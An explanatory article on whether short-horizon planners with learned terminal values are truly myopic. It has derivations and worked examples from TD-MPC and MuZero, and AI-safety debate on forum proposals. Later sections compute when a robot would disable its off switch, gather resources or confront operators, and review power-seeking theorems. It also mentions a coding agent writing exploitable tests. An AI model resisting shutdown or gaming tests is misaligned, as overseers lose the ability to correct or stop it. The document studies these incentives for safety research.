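# Whether a short planning horizon makes an agent myopic when a learned terminal value estimates the future

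## Planning horizons, value functions and the idea of a short-sighted agent

A planning agent is a program that chooses actions by predicting their consequences. Prediction takes computing time and becomes less accurate further into the future, so many planning agents simulate only a few steps before they act. The number of steps is the planning horizon, H. Some people who work on AI safety have hoped that a short horizon would make an agent safer, because it should have little reason to resist shutdown or gather resources for later. But many of these agents add to each short plan's predicted reward a learned estimate of all the reward that would come afterward. Whether such an agent is still short-sighted depends on how that estimate works. Explaining this requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward.

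### Reward and discounting

At each time step the agent is in some state (for a robot: its position, its battery charge, what is around it). It takes an action, receives a number, the reward, and arrives in a new state. A rule that picks an action for every state is a policy. The usual aim is to maximize the return, which adds up all future rewards but shrinks each one according to its delay. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

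$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor, gamma, lies between 0 and 1. When gamma is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is close to 1, a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one.

The weights in this sum add up to 1/(1 - gamma), which serves as a rough effective horizon, the span over which reward still counts substantially. With gamma at 0.99, it is 100 steps. The weights decline gradually, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. Marcus Hutter, in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, prefers a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to accumulate half of the total weight, which is about 69 for a gamma of 0.99.

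Changing the discount factor γ alone can change what an agent does. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent stands at a fork. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and -50 in that order, so its return is 50γ - 50γ². That is 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and only about 0.5 when γ is 0.99. An agent with an intermediate γ therefore goes right, while one whose γ is close to 0 or 1 does better by going left.

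### Planning a few steps at a time

In receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control, the agent works out the best sequence of H actions, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, use the method to steer trucks through highway traffic, where replanning corrects for other drivers' unexpected moves. The horizon is usually much shorter than the task because, according to *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), the computer has to finish each plan in real time.

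Suppose a household robot must carry a cup to a table on the other side of a wall. The only route goes through a door and takes 12 steps. The only reward is 10 for delivering the cup. The robot plans five steps ahead. No five-step plan reaches the table, so every plan scores zero, and the robot has no more reason to head for the door than to stand still. This robot is a truncated planner, meaning that it ignores any reward after its planning horizon of H steps. Its designers could add a small reward for each step closer to the table, but then it might walk straight up to the wall and stay there. *CarlHOI* (2026), a control system for humanoid robots that move objects, faced this problem. Its planner simulates 1.5 seconds, which may be too short to show the benefit of a detour that first takes the robot further from its goal.

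The common remedy is a value function, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from a given state. Suppose gamma is 0.99 and the robot will walk straight to the table from wherever it is. Five steps toward the door leave it seven steps from the table, in a state worth about 9.4. If it takes five steps toward the wall instead, it is 17 steps away, because it has to walk back first, and that state is worth about 8.5. If the robot still simulates only five steps but adds the value of the last simulated state, called the terminal value, to the rewards within the plan, it chooses to walk toward the door.

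Nobody has to type in the 9.4 and the 8.5. The robot can learn them by bootstrapping, which means training a value estimate on the next reward plus the estimate for the next state. The target, which *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) writes out for a short-horizon planner, is in its simplest form

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where V is the current estimate. The state right beside the table comes to be worth 10, because delivery follows on the next step. The state before it gets 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, the one before that 9.8, and so on back through the door. Each correction spans a single step, yet after enough of them the numbers describe reward that is many steps away. The idea is old. Sutton (1988) traces it to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which compared its evaluations of two successive positions and used the difference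 to correct the earlier one.

Planners that combine a very short simulation with a learned value are now common. In *DepState-JEPA* (2026), a robotics paper, the well-known planner TD-MPC2 has a horizon of three steps. It compares 512 candidate action sequences and adds a learned value at the end of each. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an older planner, PETS, has no terminal value, so it must simulate further to take distant reward into account, and the errors of its learned model compound along the way. TD-MPC2 can keep its simulation short because its value function estimates the distant reward.

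Engineers use "myopic" to describe a fault that the value function is meant to correct. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes the value function as reducing "the myopic behavior induced by short planning horizons". *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a long-run value term to the planner's score specifically to keep the planner from returning myopic plans. Safety researchers use the same word for a property they would like agents to have.

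### Three things that people call a short horizon

Part of the trouble is that "myopic" and "short horizon" can refer to three separate facts about an agent.

In one sense, an agent is myopic if its planning computation is short, meaning that it simulates only a few steps. *Planning Horizon*, a section of an online AI textbook, uses the word this way when it describes an agent that looks only one step ahead as "greedy or myopic".

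The agent may have an objective that ignores later reward. In the extreme case, gamma is 0, and *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum essay on AI safety, calls such agents "time-limited myopic". A milder version gives zero weight to all reward after some step m, as in one of the formal definitions in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Even if an agent with this objective simulated a thousand steps, nothing after step m would affect its choice.

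Alternatively, the agent's training may give no credit for later reward. The passage headed "Limited planning horizon" in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is actually about this kind of training, in which developers do not update the agent based on outcomes beyond a set time. In its example, a coding agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. If training covers both stages together, the agent can earn reward by writing tests that are easy to exploit later. Training that never spans both stages does not teach the agent to do this. Still, as *Open Problems with Myopia* stresses, myopic training might produce myopic thinking in the finished agent but does not guarantee it.

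An agent can easily have one of these without the others. A planner that simulates three steps, with a learned terminal value and a gamma of 0.99, has an objective with an effective horizon of 100 steps. A planner that simulates 100 steps with a gamma of 0.5 gives a reward ten steps away about a thousandth of its undiscounted weight.

Safety arguments need an agent that is myopic in the strict sense that its choices do not depend on consequences beyond a stated short time. A limit on simulated steps is attractive because a developer can set it with one number and anyone with access to the code can check it. The question is whether simulating few steps implies an objective that ignores later reward.

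### Why short horizons looked safe

Interest in short-sighted agents comes from a worry about instrumental incentives, which are reasons to bring something about because it helps to gain reward later, not because it earns reward itself. The usual example is staying switched on, since an agent that is switched off can do nothing more toward its objective. Other examples are gaining money, computing power and the trust of its overseers. Pursuing any of these tends to mean giving up some reward now for more later.

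Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a long-term objective gives an agent more time to gain and use power. It also makes temporary sacrifices worthwhile, such as behaving well under testing to get deployed. An agent with a short-term objective has less time, so it has weaker incentives to deceive people or acquire resources. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the same idea with a button that adds 1 point in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that maximizes only the current episode's reward should press it. Not pressing it means giving up reward now for reward later, which the essay uses to represent deception.

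In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues discussed agents that maximize only the present step's reward. They suggested that these agents might be less prone to some failures, since the behavior that causes those failures might take several steps to produce reward. They also noted that the user must then work out which actions lead to good results later.

These arguments concern the objective, whereas Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, argued for limiting the plan. Holtman's "short time horizon agent" acts forever but plans only N steps ahead, which is said to have three benefits. The agent never starts a long project to build capabilities that pay off only after N steps, which makes its actions easier to oversee. Mistakes in the reward function about the far future have no immediate safety implications. And in an open fight,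 human opponents could exploit the agent's short sight. The first benefit follows from the design, because an investment that pays off after step N adds nothing to the score of any plan. But this agent is a truncated planner, with no terminal value at step N. If one is added, the first benefit no longer follows without a further argument about what that value contains.

Carlsmith had two doubts that were more practical. People have long-term aims and will want non-myopic agents to pursue them. Training on tasks with many sequential steps also seems likely to produce long-term objectives by default.

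### A proposal for agents with a time limit

A post on an online forum about AI safety describes a hypothetical short-sighted agent, a much more powerful descendant of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which plans with a learned model of the game. The agent would maximize the expected money in a bank account for one day, then maximize the probability of shutting itself off. Satellites or space probes would jointly set the clock, presumably so that the agent could not easily tamper with it. The author conceded that the agent might do plenty of damage within the day, but thought it probably would not end the world.

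The author mainly argued that an agent that plans over a short fixed horizon is much less likely to adopt gaining capabilities and avoiding shutdown as goals. Such an agent could still have hidden copies, but they would have no reason to pursue reward after the deadline. It could also still deceive within the day. The author thought that developers already knew how to build such agents and that governments or companies could spread the practice as a norm.

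The proposal mixes two of the meanings above. A reward that stops after a day limits the objective, while "planning over a short fixed horizon" sounds like a limit on the plan. The difference is large for MuZero, the system the author names, because it searches a limited number of moves ahead and relies on a learned value to estimate what follows.

Other readers found more gaps. One pointed out that an agent told to maximize its chance of staying off might do best by making sure that nobody is left to turn it back on. Another noted that the owner of the bank account would launch a fresh copy every morning, and that these daily agents might come to set up profitable trades for one another. A third doubted this, since today's agent gains nothing by helping tomorrow's. Another objection was that limiting the explicit planner leaves the rest of the system free to plan. The example given was GPT-3,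 a language model that learned to predict one word fragment at a time but probably plans ahead anyway, because knowing where a sentence is going helps to predict its next word.

The most useful reply came from Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, who asked what happens as one gradually shortens the horizon of a very capable agent. If the agent's goals are good, shortening the horizon makes things worse at first, because the agent becomes willing to use up resources for quick gains. With further shortening the trend reverses, and the agent becomes too short-sighted to be very destructive. How short the horizon must be depends on what the agent can do, and a very capable one might do great harm within hours. Demski thought that even a horizon of seconds looked risky, so on this view nobody has grounds to call a one-day horizon safe.

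Demski's second argument starts from the fact that an agent that looks only at the present is useless for most work. Its designers will therefore want to give it a reward that reflects long-run results, and the obvious choice is the value function of a well-intentioned, far-sighted agent. But if they get that function exactly right, the myopic agent is equivalent to the far-sighted one, and the short horizon adds no safety.

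For example, suppose the robot with the cup plans only one step ahead, and its reward at each step is the long-run value of the state it enters. A step toward the door leaves 11 steps to go and gives a reward of about 9.0, while a step toward the wall leaves 13 and gives about 8.9. The robot steps toward the door, repeats this kind of choice from each new position, and reaches the table in 12 steps. It also shows any other behavior the far-sighted agent would have shown along the way, whether or not that behavior is wanted.

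Demski saw more promise in rewards that only approximate the long-run value but that people have better reason to trust, such as human judgments of individual actions. In that discussion, a designer would have to choose to include the far-sighted value. A receding-horizon planner with a learned terminal value already includes an estimate of it in every plan's score.

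## How a terminal value gives a short plan a long-run objective

A receding-horizon planner scores every candidate plan and carries out the first action of the best one, so its objective is whatever the score measures. Let $r_t$ be the predicted reward at step t of the plan, counting from 0, and let $s_H$ be the last simulated state. A truncated planner scores the plan by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

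and a planner with a terminal value scores it by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

The terminal value is a single number, but it often makes up most of the score. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and gamma is 0.99, so the total discounted return is 100. With H at 5, the simulated steps contribute 4.9 and the terminal value contributes 95.1.

Hatch and Boots (2021) say in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* that an accurate terminal value in effect lets the planner reason over an infinite horizon. This is literally true if the value is exact.

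### With an exact value, H makes no difference

Let $V^*(s)$ be the optimal value of a state, meaning the largest discounted return that any policy can obtain from there. The Bellman equation relates the optimal values of neighboring states:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \right]$$

Here s' is the state that action a leads to. The best return from s is one reward plus the discounted best return from s'. If chance plays a part, the bracket contains an average over the possible next states.

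The right-hand side contains another optimal value, so the equation applies again to that one, and then again:

$$V^*(s_0) = \max_{a_0} \left[ r_0 + \gamma V^*(s_1) \right]$$

$$= \max_{a_0, a_1} \left[ r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V^*(s_2) \right]$$

$$= \max_{a_0, \ldots, a_{H-1}} \left[ r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \ldots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H V^*(s_H) \right]$$

The last line is the planner's own score, maximized over all H-step plans. The best plan therefore scores exactly $V^*(s_0)$, whatever H is.

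The agent carries out only the plan's first action, and that action is also optimal for the infinite-horizon problem. After the first reward, the rest of any plan adds at most $\gamma V^*(s_1)$, because no continuation beats the optimal one. If the first action were worse than optimal, $r_0 + \gamma V^*(s_1)$ would be less than $V^*(s_0)$, and so would the plan's score. But the best plan scores exactly $V^*(s_0)$, so its first action must be optimal. The same argument applies when the agent plans again from the next state, and it holds for any $H \geq 1$.

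The robot with the cup shows what changes instead. It starts 12 steps from the table, delivery earns 10, and gamma is 0.99. These are the scores of its best plan for three planning horizons:

| H | Discounted reward within the plan | Discounted terminal value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.95 | 8.95 |
| 5 | 0 | 8.95 | 8.95 |
| 12 | 8.95 | 0 | 8.95 |

A plan that begins with a step toward the wall scores at most 8.78 in all three cases. The robot that simulates one step therefore makes the same choice as the robot that simulates the whole trip. Changing H changes how much of the return the program computes by simulation and how much it gets from the value function, but the objective extends equally far into the future for every H.

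Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter using a Learned Value Function*, describe the same range for a robot that pushes objects around a crowded surface. With an unlimited horizon, the robot plans all the way to the goal and ignores the value function. With a horizon of zero, which is possible because their function rates actions as well as states, the robot relies entirely on the value function and acts optimally if that function is optimal. They chose a short horizon to avoid relying entirely on either planning or the value function.

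Terminal values can also come from sources other than reinforcement learning. Hatch and Boots used a path-planning program that searches backward from the goal, building a tree of positions and recording the cost of reaching the goal from each one. Used as terminal values, these costs extend a short plan in the same way as values from reinforcement learning.

The derivation requires that, if the world contains chance, a plan can specify different later actions for different outcomes. A fixed list of actions is enough only when the outcome of each action is certain.

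### When the value is wrong

Trained value functions are exact only in very simple problems. Suppose the estimate $\hat{V}$ differs from $V^*$ by at most ε in every state. How much return can the agent lose?

Take H = 1 first. The agent compares actions by $r + \gamma \hat{V}(s')$. The error can make a poor action look better than it is by up to γε, and it can make the best action look worse by the same amount. The chosen action is therefore at most 2γε worse than the best one. The agent might make a mistake of this size at every step, and the discounted sum of all these mistakes gives the one-step bound:

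$$\text{loss} \le 2\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots) = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

For a longer plan, separate the first step from the other H - 1. Optimizing those later steps amounts to applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation H - 1 times to the estimate. Each application shrinks the largest error by a factor of gamma. This is because the rewards are the same whether one starts from the estimate or from the true values, gamma multiplies the part that differs, and taking a maximum cannot widen the gap. The true values $V^*$ stay as they are. An H-step planner therefore acts like a one-step planner whose value function is wrong by at most $\gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon$. Putting this smaller error into the one-step bound gives

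$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma \cdot \gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and gamma is 0.99, so that no state is worth more than 100. With H at 5 and an error of 0.1, the agent loses at most about 19. With an error of 1, which is just 1% of the range, the bound is about 190 and guarantees nothing, because an agent cannot lose more than 100. At that error, the bound falls slowly as H grows, from 198 at H = 1 to below 10 at about H = 300.

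Bertsekas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, a lecture at Harvard, gives the same bound, written for costs instead of rewards. Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, give one with a different denominator:

$$\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

For the two errors above, this comes to about 3.9 and 39 instead of 19 and 190. These values are smaller because the proof by Lowrey and colleagues divides time into blocks of H steps and counts only one mistake per block. The proof assumes that the agent carries out all H actions of each plan before planning again. The agent in their paper carries out only the first action before it replans, so the smaller bound can fail.

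Suppose a robot earns 0.82 per step while it stays in a room. If it leaves by a one-way corridor, it earns 1 on that step and on every later one, so with gamma at 0.99 every state has an optimal value of 100. The robot's value function is correct except that it gives 100.1 for the corridor's fourth square and 99.9 for the fifth. With H at 5, a plan to leave at once ends on the fifth square and scores 99.90. A plan to wait one step and then leave ends on the fourth and scores 99.92, so the robot waits. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it never leaves and collects 82 instead of 100. The loss of 18 is within the limit of 19 but far above 3.9. If the robot carried out all five actions before replanning, it would leave on its second step and lose only 0.18.

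Both bounds describe the worst case, in which the errors favor the wrong action at every decision. Many errors do much less harm. If the estimate is 5 too high everywhere, every plan's score rises by the same amount and the agent's choices stay the same. Errors can change its choices only if they alter the estimated differences in value between possible end states.

A large possible loss also does not make an agent myopic. The robot in the room gives up 18 units of return, but its decision still depends on the reward it expects long after its five simulated steps. An inaccurate value function can make an agent pursue distant reward badly, or pursue the wrong distant reward. It makes the agent short-sighted only if the estimate no longer reflects distant reward. In the extreme case, the estimate is zero for every state, and the score includes only the rewards from the simulated steps. A truncated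 planner is therefore a planner with a very poor value function. Lowrey and colleagues note that the error in this value function can be as large as the maximum reward divided by 1 - gamma, which is 100 here.

Experiments by Lowrey and colleagues also show that a learned value can supply an objective missing from the simulated part of a plan. In one, they removed the rewards within the plan and scored each 64-step plan only by the value of its last state. A simulated humanoid still got up from the floor. In another, a simulated hand had to turn a cube to a target orientation that changed every 75 steps. The planner treated the current target as permanent, but the value function had learned from many changes of target. Lowrey and colleagues report that it assigned higher values to states that leave many options open for the next target. Nothing in the simulated part of a plan rewarded keeping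 those options open, so the preference came from the terminal value.

### TD-MPC and TD-MPC2

Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, introduced TD-MPC, a planner for simulated robots whose score is the second formula almost unchanged. They describe planning without the terminal value as "not predictive of long-term rewards, hence a myopic solution". At each step, TD-MPC does the following:

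1. A neural network turns the current observation into a latent state, a list of 50 or 100 numbers that summarizes what matters for the task.
2. The program draws 512 random sequences of actions, plus a few more from a learned policy. The planning horizon is five steps.
3. For each sequence, a learned model predicts the next latent state and the reward, step by step. The program adds up the discounted rewards and then adds $\gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$, where $z_H$ is the last latent state. Q is an action-value function, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and continuing from there.
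4. The program keeps the 64 best sequences and shifts its random sampling toward them, giving more weight to higher scores. It repeats the sampling and scoring, usually six times in all.
5. The robot carries out the first action. Planning starts again from the new observation, with the old plan, moved forward by one step, as the starting point.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 20 times the planning horizon. Hansen and colleagues give the example of a running humanoid, where the simulation can help get the joint movements right and the value function can guide larger decisions, such as which way to run.

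H also rises gradually from 1 to 5 over the first 25,000 training steps, because the learned model is inaccurate at first and its errors would dominate a longer plan. The discount factor stays the same, so the return the planner tries to maximize is defined the same way even though the planner ends up simulating five times as far ahead.

Q learns by bootstrapping, and a slowly changing copy of Q provides the estimate for the next state and action. Finding the best next action by planning would take a lot of computation, so the learned policy chooses it instead. The policy learns to pick actions with high Q values.

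The same training also shapes the model that simulates the steps. TD-MPC uses its latent states to predict reward, the next latent state and long-run value, and the errors in all three predictions adjust the model. It does not learn to reconstruct camera images or predict every detail of its surroundings. So even the five simulated steps use states that TD-MPC has learned partly to predict distant reward.

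The successor, *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), keeps this procedure and mainly changes the networks and the training, so that a single set of settings works on 104 tasks. For example, it trains five Q-functions and uses the lower of two randomly chosen ones in each training target. Hansen, Su and Wang write that planning without a terminal value gives only a locally optimal policy, which is unlikely to solve the general problem of maximizing return. With the terminal value, they say, the score "estimates the full RL objective", meaning the infinite discounted sum of rewards. The score equals that objective only if the learned model and Q are exact, but the three-step planner is still built to maximize that objective.

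### MuZero

MuZero, the game-playing program that the forum proposal referred to, has no fixed H because it searches a tree of possible moves in which some branches go deeper than others. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes a search made up of many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree. At each step, it picks the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus, which is larger for moves that the search has rarely tried and to which the policy network gives a high probability.

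When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one new position, called a leaf. The learned model predicts the reward for getting there, and a value network estimates the return from there onward. The program then passes this estimate back up the path. For a leaf at depth l, the estimate for the position at depth k on the path is

$$G^k = r_{k+1} + \gamma r_{k+2} + \ldots + \gamma^{l-k-1} r_l + \gamma^{l-k} v^l$$

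where $v^l$ is the value of the leaf. This is the score of a short plan with a terminal value, and its planning horizon is l - k steps. Suppose that a path of three moves has predicted rewards of 0, 2 and 0 and ends in a leaf worth 40. With gamma at 0.997, the estimate at the top of the tree is about 41.6, of which 39.6 comes from the leaf. The program averages such estimates for every move in the tree, and it chooses its actual move according to how often the simulations visited each option.

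For Atari video games, MuZero runs 50 simulations per search and uses a gamma of 0.997. Each simulation adds at most one position, so no path is longer than 50 moves, and even at that depth the leaf's value keeps 86% of its weight. This discount gives an effective horizon of about 333 moves, which is about 22 seconds of play because MuZero repeats each move for four frames and the games run at 60 frames per second.

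The value network learns from games that MuZero plays. In Atari, the target for a position is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the discounted search value of the position ten moves later:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \ldots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10} \nu_{t+10}$$

Here u is the observed reward and ν is the value computed by the tree search. Since that value includes leaf values from deeper in the tree, information about later reward reaches earlier positions over many rounds of training. The number ten affects how quickly this happens, but reward more than ten moves away still counts.

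In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero runs 800 simulations per search and does not need bootstrapping. The value target for every position is the final result of the game: -1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. Because the discount factor, gamma, is 1, a win counts as much in the target for the first move as in the target for the last.

MuZero's model also learns to predict rewards, values and good moves by training on sequences of only five moves. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) show in *Proper Value Equivalence* that a model can ignore much of the world and still support optimal planning if it gives the correct long-run value for every deterministic policy. They argue that MuZero's training pushes its model toward giving the correct long-run value for the policy MuZero follows. As in TD-MPC, the short simulations rely on a model that has learned to preserve information about long-run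 return.

A developer could cut MuZero's search to a single move, which would satisfy a rule requiring a short, fixed planning horizon. The program would probably play worse, especially at Go, where deeper search helps it more than in Atari. But it would still choose each move using a value trained to predict the final result of the game.

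## When the terminal value brings back reasons to resist shutdown or gather resources

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, but its operators will switch it off after 10 steps, which ends its reward. The robot can disable the switch and earn 1 per step forever, but doing so takes two steps, during which it earns nothing. It has to start now, because the switch will be permanently out of reach after this step. Gamma is 0.99, the robot simulates five steps, and its model of the situation is correct, including the time left before the switch-off.

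### One chance to disable the switch

A truncated planner counts only the rewards of the next five steps. If the robot keeps working, these are worth 4.90. If it disables the switch, the first two are zero and the other three are together worth 2.91. So the robot keeps working, and its operators switch it off on time. The coming switch-off does not affect this choice because both plans end five steps before it.

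An exact terminal value adds an expected return of 100 for a robot whose switch no longer works and 4.90 for a robot with five steps left. Discounting over five steps multiplies both by 0.951.

| Plan | Reward within the plan | Discounted terminal value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 4.90 | 4.66 | 9.56 |
| Disable the switch | 2.91 | 95.10 | 98.01 |

Working still yields more reward in the simulated steps, but the terminal value outweighs that difference, so the robot disables the switch. Shortening the plan to H = 1 gives the same totals as before: 0 + 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 for disabling the switch and 1 + 0.99 × 8.65 ≈ 9.56 for working. The reward function gives no reward for disabling the switch, so this is the kind of instrumental incentive that a short horizon was supposed to remove.

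Even a rough value function is enough to give the robot a reason to disable its off switch. The gap between the two scores is 88.45, so the estimates for the two end states would each have to be wrong by more than 46, in opposite directions, before the robot chose to keep working instead. The estimates do have to reflect that being switched off ends the reward, and whether they do depends on how developers train the value function. The incentive is also strong enough that disabling the switch would still score higher if the robot had to give up its next 233 rewards instead of two.

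A truncated planner makes the same choice only if it simulates at least 13 steps, because that choice then gives it 11 paid steps and two unpaid ones, compared with 10 paid steps if it complies.

### A switch within reach, and an investment

The truncated planner complied partly because its only chance to disable the switch came early. Suppose the switch stays within reach the whole time. Three steps before the switch-off, the five-step planner still prefers to work, which scores 2.97, while any plan that disables the switch scores at most 2.93. Two steps before the switch-off, working scores 1.99 and disabling the switch scores 2.91, so the robot disables it. The plan now includes enough of the reward after the switch-off to make this worthwhile. With H at 4 or less, too few rewarded steps follow the two unrewarded steps spent disabling the switch, and the robot complies to the end.

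A planner with an exact terminal value would also wait until two steps remain, because a step without reward reduces the total return slightly less the later it comes. An observer would see both robots work for eight steps and then attack the switch.

The same reasoning applies to gathering resources. Suppose nobody plans to switch the robot off, but at any time it can spend three steps gathering resources, earning no reward meanwhile, to double all its later rewards. Over five steps, the truncated planner gets 3.86 by gathering resources and 4.90 by carrying on. It faces the same comparison at every later step, so it never gathers them. With an exact terminal value, gathering resources is worth 194.06 and carrying on is worth 100, so the robot starts gathering at once.

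Lowering γ, unlike lowering H, changes the objective of a planner with a terminal value. In the single-chance case, disabling the switch is worth γ²/(1 - γ) and complying is worth (1 - γ¹⁰)/(1 - γ), so the robot disables the switch when γ² + γ¹⁰ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.869. The investment is worthwhile when 2γ³ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.794.

| Situation | Smallest H at which a truncated planner makes the far-sighted choice (gamma 0.99) | Gamma above which a planner with an exact terminal value makes it (any H) |
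|---|---|---|
| One chance to disable the switch | 13 | 0.869 |
| Switch always within reach | 5 | 0.707 |
| Investment that doubles reward | 7 | 0.794 |

These thresholds correspond to effective horizons of only about three to eight steps. TD-MPC and MuZero use discount factors of 0.99 and above. But the thresholds depend on the situation. If the operators planned to switch the robot off after 100 steps instead of 10, the threshold for the single chance would rise to about 0.972, because the robot would have less to gain and would have to wait longer for it.

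Real operators seldom announce a date. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, analyzes an agent that earns a constant reward and faces a probability p of shutdown at every step. It can "confront" its operators, which costs one step's reward plus a further cost C and removes the risk for good. With C at zero, confronting pays when gamma is above

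$$\gamma^* = \frac{1-\sqrt{p}}{1-p}$$

The threshold for gamma is about 0.91 when the chance of shutdown per step, p, is 1%. It rises as shutdown becomes rarer, to just over 0.99 when p is one in 10,000. Saklakov also calculates how large C can be before confronting stops being worthwhile. With gamma at 0.99 and p at 1%, the limit is 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With gamma at 0.9 and p at 10%, it falls to 3.74. With gamma at 0.5 and p at 50%, the agent would not confront even if C were zero.

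Saklakov's model has no planning horizon, but a horizon H is easy to add. With gamma at 0.99, p at 1% and C at zero, a planner that ignores everything after H complies until H reaches 16, while a planner with an exact terminal value confronts its operators even at H = 1. Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which makes confrontation more attractive than it would be for an agent that might fail and be shut down for trying.

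### Does this hold for other rewards?

A robot that earns 1 per step for as long as it runs is an easy case, because running longer always earns more reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what optimal policies do across many reward functions. It defines a state's power as how well an optimal agent can do from that state, averaged over a range of reward functions, with some adjustments for scale. Its theorems apply to the planner in the example because a planner with an exact terminal value follows an optimal policy whatever its horizon H.

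A reward function's rewards can be reassigned among the states in many ways. In the theorems, an action "tends to be optimal" if, for every reward function, the reassignments that make it more likely to be chosen than the alternative are at least as numerous as those that make it less likely.

Suppose a path to the left leads to some set of states, and a path to the right leads to a copy of that set plus something extra. Whenever a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right strictly better. Reward functions that favor left therefore can't outnumber those that favor right. Turner and colleagues prove a result of this kind for every discount factor from 0 to 1. The result requires the copy to match the original closely, including in how long each state takes to reach, and they acknowledge that few environments have such symmetry.

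Their result about shutdown needs much less symmetry, but it concerns agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to a gamma of 1. Rewards along the way don't affect this average, so only where the agent ends up matters. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever. If it could settle in any of nine other states instead, and all ten have different rewards, shutdown is the best option in only a tenth of the ways to reassign those rewards among the states. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions. There are exceptions because the shutdown state can have a high reward here, whereas the robot in the example gets no reward once it is off.

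It is less clear how much of this holds at a gamma of 0.99. Turner and colleagues show that an action that strictly gains power at a gamma of 1 also does so at values close enough to 1, but they leave it to later work to show that such actions also tend to be optimal there. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with a gamma near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent with a gamma of 0 considers only the next state's reward, so if rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is equally likely to prefer either side of the fork.

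Saklakov cites this work for the claim that almost all reward functions lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result. One reassignment in ten is a minority, but far from negligible.

A truncated planner does not maximize the discounted return, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. Each of its plans is still optimal for a five-step problem, and in the version where the switch was always within reach, five steps were enough to give the planner a reason to resist shutdown.

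### Trained agents

Training should rule out many bad goals, so an agent's goals are not a random draw from all possible reward functions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal, and assume that the agent has learned one of these at random. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or do something else.

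The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can revisit some other states. If its discounted visits to such a state add up to more than one, a learned reward function can favor shutdown only if it gives the shutdown state the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards then makes avoiding shutdown the better choice, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly. The agent never saw either state in training, so the new reward function fits the training just as well. With n such revisitable states, every reward function that favors shutdown has n counterparts that do not, so at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% when n is nine.

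The discount factor determines how many states count. If an agent can stay in a state once it gets there, its discounted visits to that state add up to more than one with gamma at 0.99, even if it needs 450 steps to reach it. With gamma at 0.5, the total exceeds one only if the agent can reach the state on the next step. The planning horizon H is not part of this calculation if the terminal value reflects the full discounted reward.

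Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind the result: the agent learns a goal, it is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, the number of states and actions is finite, rewards are never negative, gamma is high, and no state from training can be reached from the new situation. The assumption about negative rewards matters because if the robot in the example lost 1 at every step and nothing once it was off, an exact terminal value would make it prefer to be switched off. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes earlier work on an agent like this, which heads straight for shutdown if it can, and notes that it would be fairly safe but not very useful.

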